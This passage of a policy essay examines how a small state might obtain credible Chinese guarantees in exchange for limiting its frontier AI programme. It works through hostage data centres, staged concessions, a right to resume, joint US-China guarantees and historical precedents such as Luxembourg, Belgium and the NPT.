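A data centre could serve as a hostage with less danger. Scher and colleagues mention, as an option, moving important AI infrastructure into third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if a party left the agreement. A smaller state could ask that Chinese companies build a large data centre on its territory, which they would use mostly for their own customers and lose if China broke the bargain.

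This would work like a deposit that China recovered through years of rent and profit if it kept its word. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, calls such costs "reducible" because the promiser pays at the start and recovers some of the money by following through. In his experiments, every type of cost made promises more credible when high, but only reducible costs also did so when low. Experiments with volunteers differ greatly from Chinese foreign policy, but the finding makes sense because a government that expected to break its promise would expect to lose the deposit.

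The scheme is compatible with non-alliance and resembles Chinese projects that already exist abroad, but it has practical weaknesses:

- Chips lose much of their value within a few years, so China would have to keep replacing them for the deposit to hold its worth.
- A state that seized the centre would acquire some of the computing power it had promised not to gather. It would be safer to let the state shut the centre down than to let it take the centre over.
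- China could retaliate, and a small economy might suffer more from losing Chinese trade than China would from losing one building.
- Washington might treat the centre as a breach of its export controls or as a base for spying.

Engineers might one day build some of the rules into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines agreements that chips would enforce or help to verify. It warns that a side that had secretly prepared a way around the restrictions could gain a lead while the others were still trying to unlock their chips. A small state using chips designed in China would struggle to find such a workaround.

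### Stages and the right to resume

Powell's finding about rapid shifts suggests that a state should give up its programme slowly. It might stop the largest training runs in the first year, accept a cap on chips in the third and close certain research in the fifth, with China delivering something of lasting value before each step. If China failed to deliver, the state would have lost only one step. In a model of Fearon's that Powell discusses, two states bargaining over territory never go to war as long as each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. War can break out when a concession shifts the balance suddenly, as the loss of a mountain pass might. For AI, the equivalent might be the breakup of the last experienced team, so the state should leave that step until the end.

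The state could also insist on a right to resume if the benefits stopped. In the worked example, a promise of 10 a year with a *p* of 0.7 was worth 30. If the state could then restart a programme still worth 100, the whole bargain would be worth about 115, slightly more than not signing. If the years of waiting had cut the programme's value to 50, the bargain would be worth only about 72, and the state should refuse it. The value of a right to resume therefore depends on the engineers and machines the state retains. It would need to keep a university department, some smaller models in training and perhaps a store of sealed chips that inspectors visited.

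A right to resume is compatible with non-alliance because it has nothing to do with alliances, but it conflicts with the purpose of the limit. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that leaves must give twelve months' notice and spend that time helping to certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards, because one departure might set off a race. A right to resume is meant to let a state go back to development. Both positions are reasonable. A possible compromise is to let a state that did not get what it was promised return to the size of training run it had reached before the agreement, but no larger.

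*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that governments may have more confidence in an exit condition that has worked in earlier agreements. The best-known precedent, in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, is discouraging. It lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests, and North Korea used it while developing nuclear weapons.

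### A joint guarantee with the United States

A promise by both AI powers would cover the two most dangerous potential bullies, but much would depend on whether its wording bound each of them separately. In 1867 the European powers put Luxembourg's neutrality under their "collective guarantee". Within weeks the British government said this obliged Britain to act only if all the other guarantors did, which made the guarantee useless against any guarantor. The same powers had guaranteed Belgium in 1839 in terms that Britain read as binding on each of them. When Germany, one of the guarantors, invaded Belgium in 1914, Britain went to war. Britain had its own reasons to keep Germany away from the Channel, but the treaty helped the government persuade Parliament and the public.

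A state offered a joint guarantee should ask China and the United States to promise "jointly and separately", so that a breach by one would not release the other from its promise. China's non-alliance doctrine would rule out only a promise to fight.

Neither government has offered a joint guarantee to any third state, and it is hard to see what would make either punish the other for breaking one. The more realistic advantage is that such a guarantee might come with limits on both powers' own AI, which would leave each with less power to abuse.

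### In favour of a looser tie

A state might reasonably prefer a weak Chinese promise to a strong one if the weak promise leaves it free to keep close ties with other countries, as China's partnerships usually do. At a press conference on 26 November 2026, Dai said that China had never asked South Korea to choose between Washington and Beijing and that it respected the Korean-American alliance. Feigenbaum compares China's diplomacy to an investor's diversified portfolio, and China's partners can also spread their ties among several countries.

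Two unreliable promises are worth more than one. Suppose China and the United States each offer a state the same AI services, each offer has a *p* of 0.7, and the state loses the services only when both offers have ended. If the offers fail independently, the pair is worth about 41, compared with 30 for one alone. That is roughly the value of a single promise with a *p* of 0.8, a useful gain but much less than a reliable partner would provide.

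A loose partnership also puts the state at less risk of being pulled into China's wars. An alliance with mutual obligations might require it to help China in a war over Taiwan, whereas under a partnership it could stay neutral without breaking its word.

*How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* argues that a state protected by a credible nuclear guarantee may draw back from the alliance, limit it, or build up its own forces, sometimes including nuclear weapons. Such a state can fear being dragged into a nuclear war as much as being abandoned. If the same were true of AI, a very firm Chinese guarantee might make a partner more eager to have its own frontier system.

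China's tolerance of other friendships has limits, though. Dai also complained that Washington's plans to modernise the alliance with Seoul implied "targeting China", and said that Beijing did not want the alliance to become a tool against it. The Korea Times linked his remarks to those of the American commander in South Korea, who in May had called the country "the dagger in the heart of Asia" as seen from China's coast. AI could cause a similar quarrel. If a state ran its hospitals on Chinese models and its air defences on American ones, China and the United States would each suspect that the other had access to too much information.
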